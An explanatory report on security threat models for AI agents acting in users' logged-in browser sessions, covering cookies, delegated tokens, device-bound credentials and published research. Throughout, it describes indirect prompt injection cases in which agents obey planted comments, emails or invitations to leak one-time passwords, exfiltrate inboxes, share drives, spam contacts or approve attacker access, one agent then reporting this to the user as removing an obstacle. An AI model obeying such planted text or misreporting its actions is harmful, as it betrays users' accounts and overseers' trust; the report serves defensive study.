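# Security threat models for AI agents that act in a user's logged-in sessions

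## What does it mean for an AI agent to act in a user's logged-in session?

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites until it has finished a task the user described in ordinary language, such as comparing utility tariffs or updating a customer record. Many tasks worth delegating require a login, so the companies that sell these agents let them work where the user has already signed in. *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI's manual for one such product, lists Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce and a company's internal tools among the suggested uses.

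When an AI agent acts in a user's logged-in session, the service treats the agent's requests as the user's own. This makes the agent convenient to use, but it also creates the security problem. Strangers write much of what an agent reads on the web, and an agent that mistakes their text for the user's instructions will act on it with access to the user's accounts.

### Sessions, cookies and delegated tokens

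HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, handles each request separately. After a server checks a user's password, it cannot connect later requests with that check unless the browser sends something that links them. The usual link is a cookie, a small piece of data made up of a name and a value. The server sends the cookie in its response, and the browser stores it and returns it with later requests to that server. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard for cookies, gives the example of a session identifier named "SID" with a value of sixteen letters and digits. When a user logs in, the server records which user the value belongs to, then looks up the value on later requests instead of asking for the password again. This signed-in state is the session, and the cookie containing the value is the session cookie.

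A server can limit a cookie's scope by specifying which hosts and paths should receive it and when it expires. By default, the browser returns the cookie only to the server that set it and deletes it when the browsing session ends, but the server can keep people signed in after a restart by adding an expiry date. None of these settings restricts what a request does, so the same cookie goes out with a request to show the inbox and with a request to empty it. The cookie also carries no information about who composed the request, so the service treats whoever sends it as the user unless it adds a further check, such as asking for the password again before a payment.

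Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* describes an agent with its own browser. An "Import cookies" button copies signed-in state into that browser, site by site, from Chrome, Firefox and some other browsers, so the user does not have to log in again on those sites. Banking, email and sign-in-provider sites are labelled and appear at the top of the list. When OpenAI retired its own browser in 2026, it warned people in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* not to share exported cookie or session files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files might give.

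A delegated token is a different sort of credential that lets a program use part of a user's account without the password. Services usually issue it through a standard called OAuth. The program requests access, and the service shows the user a consent screen and issues the token if the user approves. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, identifies such a grant by the client (the program requesting access), the account, and the scope (what the program may do there). If a scheduling program's scope covers only reading a calendar, the service will refuse a request to send mail with that token. A program that later needs more access has to request it. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, for instance, handles any additional access through a separate permission flow.

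So a token can give a program less access than a session would, but how much that helps depends on the token's scope. A program with permission to send mail can still send it to the wrong person, and a token that covers a whole account is not much safer than a session.

### One step of the agent's loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces only text, so ordinary software around it, called the harness, has to carry out its actions. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that most browser agents share. The harness captures the state of the current tab and passes it to the model, which picks an action from a fixed set (click, scroll, type, navigate) and fills in the details, such as an address or the number of a page element. The harness executes the action in the browser and captures the new state, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that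 the task is complete.

Some harnesses capture the page as a screenshot, sometimes with numbered labels drawn over the buttons so that the model can answer "click 5". Others send the model text. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), whose author founded a company that makes one, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)", which takes more than 100 lines of HTML in the page's source code. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page for screen readers. In that tree, the field takes only two entries, a heading and a text box with the reference number 39. To fill it in, the model produces a short structured command that gives the action (type), the element number (39) and the text. The harness then finds the element and enters the characters.

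Vardanyan found that models working from screenshots often miss small, crowded targets like the days in a date picker, while the accessibility tree can leave out controls that a site's developers never labelled. Production systems therefore tend to combine screenshots with the accessibility tree.

Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the model receives the user's task and the page's contents together, as one input. The harness can mark which part is which, but the marking works only if the model follows it. Second, as Meng and colleagues stress, the actions have no fixed meaning. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands and what the page looks like at that moment, so a rule that permits clicking permits both.

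### Four arrangements

Products differ in where the agent runs and whose session or token it uses, and both affect what an attacker could reach through it.

An agentic browser has the agent built in. The user browses and signs in as in any other browser, and the agent works with the same cookies. The best-known early example was OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, whose launch on October 21, 2025 was reported that day in Fortune's *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025). OpenAI announced its retirement the following July and switched it off on August 9, 2026. Perplexity sells Comet, and Google has added an Auto Browse feature to Chrome that can fill shopping carts and make reservations, though only paying subscribers in India and the United States can use it, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT takes on Google Gemini in Chrome with new AI features*. Microsoft made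 agentic browsing in Edge for Business generally available in November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026). Microsoft's agent works under the user's existing access rights and hands logins and payments back to the user. A preview feature gives each managed agent a separate window and its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, but these agents also work under the user's access rights.

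A browser extension lets an agent work in the browser a person already uses. Claude in Chrome acts on the page in front of the user, with their accounts already open, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists it for all paid plans. After closing Atlas, OpenAI upgraded its Chrome extension in October 2026 so that ChatGPT can send messages and fill out forms in the user's own tabs on every plan, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. The permissions Chrome may ask the user to accept for OpenAI's extension include reading and changing all data on all websites and accessing the page debugger. These permissions give the extension nearly full access in the browser, so the narrower limits come from OpenAI's software, which by default makes the agent ask before it uses a new site.

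Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run on the user's computer and can use its command line. Their commands normally run with the user's permissions unless the product restricts them, so the agent may access files and any delegated tokens that other programs have stored there. A user can also start a Claude in Chrome task from Claude Code, and Codex can switch to Chrome when it needs a logged-in page. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and operate desktop applications. Such an agent may therefore have access to a logged-in session, several tokens and the user's files at once.

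Vendors have also built browsers into their desktop applications that keep the agent out of the user's everyday browser. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app has its own state and does not use the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Claude Cowork's browser works similarly until the user presses the import button. The agent's location is also less obvious with these products, since a Cowork session runs in the cloud while the browser it controls runs on the user's computer.

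A cloud agent runs on the vendor's machines and connects to the user's accounts from there. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and signed-in sessions and uses none of those on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. At launch, it worked only on public pages. Now it pauses at a login page and shows a form that sends the user's password straight to the remote browser, so the model never sees it. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found the cloud browser still signed in when he returned from a Mac. Hiding the password is useful because a deceived model can't reveal it, but the agent can still act in the user's account through the open session. ChatGPT may instead use a connected app,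 typically with a delegated token and the scope the user approved.

The number of accounts exposed to an agent depends on the browser session it uses, regardless of how good the model is. An agent extension in a user's everyday Chrome profile can potentially reach every site where the user is logged in, subject to the product's permission settings. If the user instead signs a cloud browser in to one utility company, only that account is exposed.

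### Origins and planted instructions

Browsers already have a way of keeping websites apart. They divide the web into origins, an origin being the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin from reading the content of another. Suppose someone has a webmail inbox open in one tab and a recipe blog in the next. The blog's page can run scripts, and the user has signed in to the mail service in the same browser, but a script on the blog cannot read the inbox, because the two hosts differ. Without that rule, opening any page would mean showing its author one's mail. (Cookies follow a slightly looser boundary. Barth notes that browsers share them across all the ports of a host, although the same-origin policy treats each port as separate.)

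The policy governs scripts, so a browser agent with permission to use both tabs can read the recipe and then the inbox, as its user could, and may carry information from one to the other. It also reads everything else on the recipe page, including the comments.

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker leaves text where an agent will read it during its task, and the agent takes that text as an instruction. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent, unlike someone who types a manipulative request into the chat. The attacker doesn't need to run a script or have the user's password or session cookie. Researchers have used indirect prompt injection to steer several products on the market, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say in their user guides that their safeguards do not eliminate the risk.

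### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is older than the web. *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record statistics on how people used the programming language. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records with the debugging output.

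The user chose a file they had no right to access, and the compiler accessed it using its own authority. A program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another is called a confused deputy.

Hardy finds problems with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX, since somebody with proper access might want output there. Blocking the billing file by name protects only one of many sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whose authority it was using for each operation, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and carry permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output in a certain file gives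 the compiler a capability for that file, so a user who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

For a browser agent, the session corresponds to the compiler's permission, and the page corresponds to the user who supplied the file name. Hossen built a test of this with simulated services, in which a support worker asks the agent to summarise a page about a billing export. Someone has added a note to the page, with a link, suggesting that the work is waiting on an access review. The agent follows the link to a consent screen and approves a third party's access to the account, although the worker never mentioned granting access. Nothing checks whether the session's authority should be used for the request that the page led to.

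Meng and colleagues say the session gives the agent ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to every action a program takes, whatever the reason. The compiler's licence to write in SYSX was also ambient. It was intended for the statistics file but also covered the billing file.

The comparison is imperfect because the agent's case involves an additional failure, the model's mistake about whose instructions count. Hardy's compiler took a file name as input from its user and used it as a file name, and he insists that the code was correct when it was written. A browser agent asked to summarise a page should not take instructions from that page at all. Better training may make that mistake rarer, but the agent would still have the same ambient authority whenever it made one.

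Web developers already know one confused deputy problem, cross-site request forgery, in which a page on one site gets the browser to send a request to another and the browser attaches the user's cookies. Services defend against it by requiring evidence that a request came from their own form. Hossen points out that this defence does not distinguish an agent's request from its user's, because the agent opens the service's real form and submits it.

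## How does the threat differ from that of conventional malware?

Conventional malware is code that an attacker runs on a victim's computer. An attacker who plants text for a logged-in agent to read needs neither code on that computer nor stolen credentials, so defences that look for hostile programs or stolen logins have much less to detect. The attack is somewhat less reliable, however, because a model may ignore or misread the text.

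The table below compares the two threats at each stage of an attack. The malware column describes an infostealer, which collects passwords and cookies. The agent column assumes a browser agent that cannot use the command line.

| Stage | Infostealer | Planted text and a logged-in agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The user runs a malicious download, or the attacker exploits a software flaw | The agent reads a page, email or document containing the attacker's text |
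| Code execution | The attacker's program runs on the computer | None; the model picks actions and the harness carries them out |
| Credentials | The program copies passwords, session cookies or tokens | The attacker needs none, because the browser sends the user's cookie |
| Privileges | Those of the user's account on the computer, or more if the program exploits a further flaw | Whatever the agent can do on the sites where it is signed in |
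| Persistence | The program restarts with the computer, or the stolen cookie keeps working until it expires | The text stays where the agent may read it again, or enters the agent's long-term memory |
| Remote control | The program takes commands from the attacker's server | Rare; the attacker usually has to write all the instructions in advance |
| Movement between systems | The attacker uses stolen credentials or network flaws | The agent opens another signed-in site, or passes the text to other people's agents |
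| Removal of data | The program uploads it to the attacker's server | The agent emails, posts or shares it |
| Traces left | Files, processes and connections on the computer, and often an unfamiliar machine in the service's log | Normal browser activity on the computer, and actions under the user's name in the service's log |

### What changes at each stage

An infostealer attack usually begins when someone downloads malware by mistake, according to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), a post on Google's blog. The malware then copies the cookies it finds or waits for the user to log in to more accounts. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much weaker attacker, who cannot run code or hijack a session and can only influence what the agent reads, for instance by posting a review or buying an advertisement.

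Malware normally starts with the rights of the user's account on the computer, whereas an agent's privileges come from the browser and can include permissions the user granted long ago for another purpose. Shapira and colleagues give the example of someone who once let a video-meeting site use their camera. An attacker could then plant text that leads an agent in that browser to join a meeting with the camera on, without exploiting any flaw in the operating system.

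Some researchers nevertheless classify planted text as malware. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) call it "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages, much like those in the table. Their version of privilege escalation is jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They note that an attacker can skip this stage if the model would perform the action anyway. Sharing a file is one example, since users often ask agents to do it.

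They also distinguish two kinds of persistence. The text may stay in a document or calendar invitation until the agent retrieves it, or it may enter the assistant's long-term memory and become part of every later conversation. Olejnik's *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers* describes an attack of the second kind on ChatGPT, in which a malicious page used the signed-in user's cookies to write an instruction into the account's memory. ChatGPT then loaded the instruction in chats on all the user's devices. Reinstalling the browser would not have removed it, because the memory belonged to the account.

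Remote control is harder to achieve because the attacker's text has to persist and the agent has to keep fetching new instructions from the internet. Only two of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues tabulate include it. Spreading is more common. In Morris II, a research demonstration from March 2024, email assistants copied the attacker's text into outgoing messages, which other people's assistants then read.

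The word "promptware" fits what planted text can achieve better than it fits how the text works. Antivirus software has no program to examine, and Padfield (2026), in *Your EDR is working exactly as intended*, notes that security software on the computer sees only a well-behaved browser process. (Padfield's employer, Push Security, sells monitoring inside the browser.)

### The same contract, stolen twice

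Suppose a purchasing manager keeps a supply contract among thousands of other files in a cloud drive, and a competitor wants a copy. The manager uses a browser agent in a browser that is signed in to the drive.

If the competitor uses an infostealer, they must first get it running on the manager's computer. Download warnings, antivirus software, or endpoint detection and response (EDR) may prevent this. EDR software records activity on a computer and raises alerts when it looks suspicious. The infostealer must then find the drive's session cookie in the browser's files or memory. Browsers can encrypt stored cookies, but Ackerman and colleagues say that software alone cannot reliably protect them on any operating system once sophisticated malware is on the machine.

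The program must next send the cookie past any network filter, and the drive must accept it from the competitor's computer. To block it, the drive can use device binding, explained below, or check for an unfamiliar location or browser. If the drive accepts the cookie, the competitor can easily search the drive, open a few wrong files and download the right one. Alerts on unusual downloads may catch this, and the drive's log may help the company work out later what happened.

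If the competitor plants text instead, they must first put it somewhere the manager's agent will read it, perhaps in a shared document or a comment on a supplier's page. A spam filter or moderator might remove the text, but there is no malicious program to block. The attack also depends on the manager giving the agent a task that leads it to the text. A separate browser profile for the agent, with no login to the drive, would defeat the attack at this point.

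For the attack to work, the model must then treat the text as part of its task, despite its training and any filter the vendor runs on incoming pages. The agent must next open the drive and find the contract using a description the competitor wrote without seeing the files. The drive is unlikely to block the agent's request, since it comes from the usual browser after a proper login. The product may ask the manager for approval before the agent visits a new site.

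Finally, the agent has to get the contract to the competitor by sharing the file, emailing it or typing its text into a form. The company can block sharing with outsiders, and the drive or the agent's vendor can require confirmation. The manager might also notice, but can't rely on the agent's own report for a warning. In one of Hossen's tests, GPT-5.5 approved a stranger's access to an account and told the user that this had removed an obstacle.

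An infostealer attack is hardest at the beginning, because once the attacker has a working cookie, they can look around the account and correct mistakes. Planting text for an agent to read is easy, but the attacker then has to guess the agent's task, which model it uses and what is in the user's drive. Stopping infostealers mostly means keeping hostile code off the computer and preventing stolen cookies from working elsewhere, but neither measure affects attacks that use planted text.

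### Why multi-factor login does not stop the agent

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. It protects the login itself, but Helme points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless* that even the strongest login leaves the browser with an ordinary session cookie. An infostealer bypasses the second factor by copying that cookie afterwards. The agent doesn't need to bypass it, because the user has already logged in before the agent starts.

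An agent that can read email may even expose the user's second authentication factor. Hossen cites a demonstration against Perplexity's Comet in which a comment on a public page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it where the attacker could see it.

Services can require fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, which is known as step-up authentication. This could stop a deceived agent if the proof requires the user to do something the agent cannot. Hossen's test service never required it, so those experiments did not measure how well it works. A cloud drive could require a code before someone shares a document outside the company, but requiring one every time someone opens a document would be impractical.

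### What device-bound session credentials do

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC) are a newer defence against cookie theft. When a user logs in, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that session. It keeps the private key in security hardware, such as the Trusted Platform Module in a Windows computer or the Secure Enclave in a Mac, and sends the public key to the service. The service then issues a short-lived cookie. Helme suggests a lifetime of three to five minutes at most.

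To renew the cookie, the browser must sign a challenge from the service with the private key. The service checks the signature against the public key and sends a new cookie. A thief with only the old cookie cannot produce the signature, so the stolen session soon stops working. A quick thief might still download one contract before the cookie expires, but selling the access is much harder. Ackerman and colleagues, who say that thieves often bundle and trade such access, report a "significant reduction" in theft of protected sessions but give no figure.

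W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC, 2025) protects specifically against use of a session on another machine. The draft says that DBSC will not stop an attacker who is on the user's device from using the session there. Malware may be unable to copy the private key but can probably still get the device to sign with it. Malware that tampers with the browser at registration can bind the session to a key the attacker controls. The draft argues that DBSC improves security by forcing malware to act on the victim's computer, where defenders can find it more easily.

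Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) don't stop a deceived agent, because the agent already acts in the user's browser. The browser renews the cookie as usual, which confirms only that the right device is present. DBSC can also make malware easier to detect by forcing attackers to act on the user's device, but this doesn't help here, since there may be no malicious program on the device to find. Running the agent in the cloud makes no difference in principle, because the login would bind the session to the vendor's machine and the planted text would reach the agent there.

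DBSC needs support from both the browser and the website, and its deployment is still at an early stage in 2026. Google announced public availability on Windows in April with Chrome 146. By late May, DBSC was on by default for Workspace users in Chrome on Windows, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reports that macOS support followed gradually from Chrome 147. Microsoft has run a trial in Edge, but in November Vercel's technology chief still described Chrome on Windows and macOS as the only supported browser, in Help Net Security's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026).

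Few websites outside Google have adopted Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Report URI, a web-security service, has offered DBSC at every login since September 1 and believes it was among the first to do so in production. Three weeks later, 67.7% of its active sessions were bound to a device (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Its customers are mostly developers and security professionals, so the figure is a poor guide to other sites. Vercel, a web-hosting company, began its rollout in November and is proceeding slowly, partly because OAuth apps needed special handling. It is working on a different mechanism for its command-line tool.

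Browsers without DBSC fall back to ordinary cookies, which makes adoption easier but leaves users of those browsers exposed to cookie theft. Most websites probably still issue cookies that work on any machine, so the infostealer remains a practical way to steal the contract.

### Older attacks that borrow a valid session

Attackers were misusing other people's sessions long before browser agents existed. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares its attacks on several agentic browsers to cross-site request forgery and to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs as part of another site's page. The standard defences against these older attacks tend to rely on something irregular in how the request was made, which is missing when an agent opens the genuine page and submits it in the normal way.

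Man-in-the-browser malware infects the browser and acts inside the user's session, for example by changing the recipient of a bank transfer as the user submits it. Binding the session cookie to the device doesn't help because the cookie stays on the device, and the main defence is to detect or remove the malware. That defence fails against a deceived agent because the agent is a product the user chose to install. Some banks also show the transfer details on a second device and ask for approval there. This can still work against a deceived agent if the user reads the details and the agent has no access to the second device.

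To prevent cross-site request forgery, services commonly put an unpredictable value, called an anti-forgery token, in their own forms and reject submissions without it. The same-origin policy stops an attacker's page from reading the token. Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that begin on another site. Neither defense blocks an agent that submits the genuine form, because the browser sends the token with the form and the request begins on the service's own page.

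Hossen considers clickjacking a closer parallel. The attacker loads the service's real page in a disguised frame, so a user who thinks they are clicking something harmless presses a real button. Services prevent this by telling browsers not to display their pages inside other sites. That defense doesn't apply when an agent follows a link, because the page opens in its own tab rather than in a frame.

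Consent phishing most closely resembles the case of the billing export. The attacker registers an application and lures a signed-in person to the provider's genuine consent screen, hoping they will approve the application's request for access. Because the screen is genuine, checks for forged pages don't catch the attack. The remaining defence is for the person to read the screen and notice that something is wrong, but when an agent is acting in the session, there may be nobody reading it.

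In Hossen's main tests, agents without a defence approved the request in all 53 consent runs, even though the page they read displayed an access code containing the word "privileged". In ten of those runs, the page also asked the reader to review the request first. The tests used simulated pages and two models, and did not include the administrator approval that some organisations require for sensitive access.

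Hossen also had the server refuse any approval that the user's task had not named. No access was granted in those runs, but in 49 of 53 the agent's final answer told the user to approve the request as a next step. A user who followed this advice would complete the phishing attack themselves.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Instructions planted in a page are less reliable than conventional malware, but how much less depends on the target. On one version of Hossen's pages, a plainly worded note succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 4 of 10 with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. A less direct note in small print succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4. Conventional malware can fail too, but its author can test the code on a copy of the target system and expect it to behave much the same way each time.

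An attacker who is after one particular contract may get only a few chances, and Shapira and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot see how the model responds. For an attacker who will take any victim, even a low success rate could be worthwhile because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, a single planted page can reach every user whose agent reads it.

A logged-in agent can also do harm with no attacker involved, for example by carrying private information from one site to another. In another test by Hossen, the user asked the agent to approve access to the account Billing Workspace Archive, but an ordinary page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong approval in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight. The test server blocked the requests, but a normal service would have had no obvious reason to. Scanning for malicious text would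 not have prevented the mistake, because the page contained none.

One kind of attack can also lead to the other. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on a group of shopping agents that encounter a session error and look for help in a forum. The attacker's advice there leads them to upload session cookies and tokens, supposedly to fix the error. The attacker can then proceed as after an infostealer attack, and device binding becomes useful again because the attacker is on another machine.

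Agents with more access to the computer weaken the distinction further. Some browser agents can read local files, and Shapira and colleagues demonstrated attacks that extracted them. If an agent can also use a command line, planted text can lead it to download and run the attacker's program. Brodt and colleagues list a case from August 2025 in which a website led Devin, an AI coding agent, to run code that connected to a server for controlling malware. The attacker's code then runs on the same machine as the agent, which may be the user's own computer or the vendor's. If EDR is installed on that machine, it can observe the attacker's process.

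## Who can attack such an agent, and by what routes?

Anyone who can put text where a logged-in agent will read it can try to misuse the user's accounts. Security researchers have done so with a Reddit comment, an email, a calendar invitation, a web page and a link, and have also commanded an agent from another browser extension. The routes differ in what the attacker must control and who can close them.

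### Assets, trust and goals

A threat model defines what is worth protecting, whom the defender trusts, what the attacker can do and which attacks are out of scope. For a logged-in agent, the assets are the private data in the user's accounts, the ability to spend money, send messages or delete data there, and control over who else has access. Depending on the product, local files, saved passwords and the agent's memory may also be at risk.

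Researchers generally treat the user, the browser and the harness as trusted. They also assume that the operators of sites where the user has accounts are honest, although those sites publish other people's text. The model is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, assumes that it has no harmful intent of its own but that an attacker can get it to follow any instruction it reads.

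An attacker may only want to read something, like the competitor who wanted the supply contract, or may want the agent to act. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertisement on a shopping site that leads an agent to buy something with the user's saved payment method. The third goal is lasting access. In Hossen's study, agents approved access for outside programs or registered a webhook, an address to which a service keeps sending the account's events. Both continue to work after the agent's session ends, so the attacker no longer needs the agent, and repairing it later does not shut the attacker out.

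Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, has described three conditions that together make an agent easy to exploit. As Meng and colleagues summarise them, the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send information out. The theft in the contract example required all three. The cloud drive held the private data, a comment on a supplier's page was the untrusted content, and the drive's sharing function let the agent send the data out.

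Meng and colleagues point out that browser agents meet all three conditions just by clicking, typing and opening pages. Their ability to send data out is especially hard to remove, because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs it, and the address in that request can contain data.

Willison's conditions fit data theft better than an attacker's other goals. An agent that deletes files or buys a tablet for a stranger does harm even if no private data leaves the account. An attacker can cause this harm if the agent has access to the account and reads untrusted text, and a defence that only monitors outgoing data would miss it.

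Most of this research leaves out attackers who don't need the agent. Hossen excludes anyone who already has a session in the user's account or controls the browser. Iqbal excludes attackers who could reach their goal with their own scripts, and those who only want to make the agent fail at its task. Zverev and colleagues exclude attacks on the browser or the website itself, such as cross-site scripting, and assume the established defences against these attacks work.

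### How three research papers define the attacker

The table compares the assumptions behind three proposed defences: SPIDES, CELLMATE by Meng and colleagues, and the server-side check that Hossen tested.

| Assumption | Zverev and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Hossen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker's text can appear | On the attacker's own site, in a post on a trusted site, or in an embedded frame such as an advertisement | In untrusted parts of a trusted site, or on a site the user sends the agent to by mistake | On one page the agent reads, at a different origin from the service under attack |
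| What the attacker wants | To extract private data or cause a consequential action in the user's account | To read or alter the user's data | To obtain lasting access that the user's task did not name |
| How the model responds | The attacker chooses its output whenever it has read untrusted text | The attacker may use any injection technique | Two commercial models respond as they normally would |
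| What the websites do | Operators label their content, and the user has accounts only on sites they trust | Developers list what each kind of request does | The service acts on any request that arrives in the user's session |
| What is out of scope | Attacks on the browser or the website itself | Malicious extensions, and whether untrusted text influenced a permitted request | Anyone who controls the task, the model, the browser or the network |

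Zverev and colleagues make the most pessimistic assumption about the model, which is that the attacker writes its output. A defence that holds under this assumption will also hold if the model improves or gets worse. Hossen's attacker can reach less but knows the agent's software, the model, the layout of the service and the defence in place.

These choices affect what counts as a successful defence. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to comments on a project page, and one comment leads it to include private data in a reply. CELLMATE would allow this if its policy allowed replies, because Meng and colleagues do not try to track what influenced a permitted request. Zverev and colleagues would count the same reply as a successful attack, because it reveals private data to people who should not have it.

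None of the three papers covers malicious browser extensions. Meng and colleagues remark that a user who has one "has bigger problems than prompt injection attackers". That is reasonable if the extension can already read every page, but less so if it can do little unless it can command an agent.

### People who post on a trusted site

A stranger who can post a comment is about the weakest attacker in any of these models, yet the best-documented case involves one. Brave, which makes a browser and was building its own agent, examined Perplexity's Comet in July 2025. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes in full the attack mentioned earlier, in which Comet gave away a one-time password.

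The attacker in Brave's demonstration controlled one Reddit comment, placed behind a spoiler tag that hid the text until a reader clicked it. The user opened the thread and clicked Comet's button for a summary. Comet gave the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions. The agent looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and got Perplexity to send a one-time password. It read the password in the user's open Gmail, then posted the address and password in a Reddit reply. With these, the attacker could take over the Perplexity account.

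Stopping the agent from contacting unfamiliar sites would not have kept the password private, because it left through Reddit, where the user had started.

Brave reported the problem on July 25, and Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but a retest showed that the fix was incomplete. By August 13 the attack no longer seemed to work, so Brave published its account on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

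Meng and colleagues discuss a similar attack on Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI. The user asked it to investigate an issue on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone can post an issue to a public project. Following the text of the issue, the agent went to Hacker News, a discussion site where the user was logged in, fetched the user's private email address, and passed it to a site the attacker ran. The attack didn't require a security flaw in GitHub or Hacker News.

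Zenity presented the largest set of demonstrations so far at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The demonstrations covered agents from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, according to Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. One target was ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI switched off a few days later.

The Atlas attack began with a comment planted on X. The user asked the agent to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, but the comment sent the agent to the attacker's page, as SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains. The agent then opened WhatsApp Web and sent a phishing message to all the user's contacts. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam to all your WhatsApp*, the message asked recipients to sign up too, so the attack could spread from person to person.

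Zenity also got Atlas to put a tablet in the user's Amazon cart and add the attacker's delivery address. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase itself but not from asking Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to do it, and Rufus placed the order.

Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI replied that it was researching prompt injection, that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections now covered browsing in the ChatGPT app, but SecurityWeek described the findings as unpatched in August. OpenAI had acknowledged in December 2025 that Atlas's agent mode "expands the security threat surface", as Fortune (2025) reported. Zenity's researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the products they tested.

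### People who send email and calendar invitations

An attacker can target one person by email, without having to hope that the person's agent will open a particular thread. The attacker only needs the address of someone who lets an agent read their inbox.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's browser extension. The attacker controlled one email, which looked like an invitation to coffee. When the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, the email's text led Claude to use a tool that runs scripts in web pages. The script ran in the signed-in browser and sent the contents of the inbox to Zenity's server. Claude then gave the user the requested summary.

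In other versions, the script shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker, or took login codes from the inbox so the attacker could take over accounts at Slack, X and Claude.ai. Zenity notes that the files would stay shared even after the user changed their password or ended their sessions. An attacker could therefore use a single email to achieve all three goals of reading data, acting in the account and gaining lasting access.

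This case falls between planted text and malware, because the attack began with text but the attacker's own code, running inside a web page with the user's session, carried out much of it. Zenity calls the whole series "zero-click", but *Claude in Chrome* qualifies that label. In the mode where Claude asks before acting, the script tool still worked, but the Drive attack required the user to approve a plan that included Drive.

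Anthropic closed Zenity's first report, sent in December 2025, as "informative". HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, closed a second one in January as a duplicate, and Anthropic later said it was ineligible for its disclosure programme. When Zenity published its findings, it said the weaknesses were still there.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. The attacker sent an invitation that looked like a job interview. When the user asked Comet to accept it, text in the description directed the agent to the attacker's website for further instructions. Comet then searched the user's computer, opened a file of credentials and sent its contents to the attacker in the URL of a page it loaded. In one version, Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data, and in another it displayed none.

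Zenity reported this in October 2025. Perplexity classified it as critical and changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files, a protection that does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Zenity confirmed in February 2026 that the fix worked. However, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, Zenity bypassed the block twice.

A related attack used the unlocked 1Password extension in the same browser to take over the user's whole password vault. Perplexity and 1Password released fixes, but users had to turn some of them on, so The Decoder described the default configuration as still exposed.

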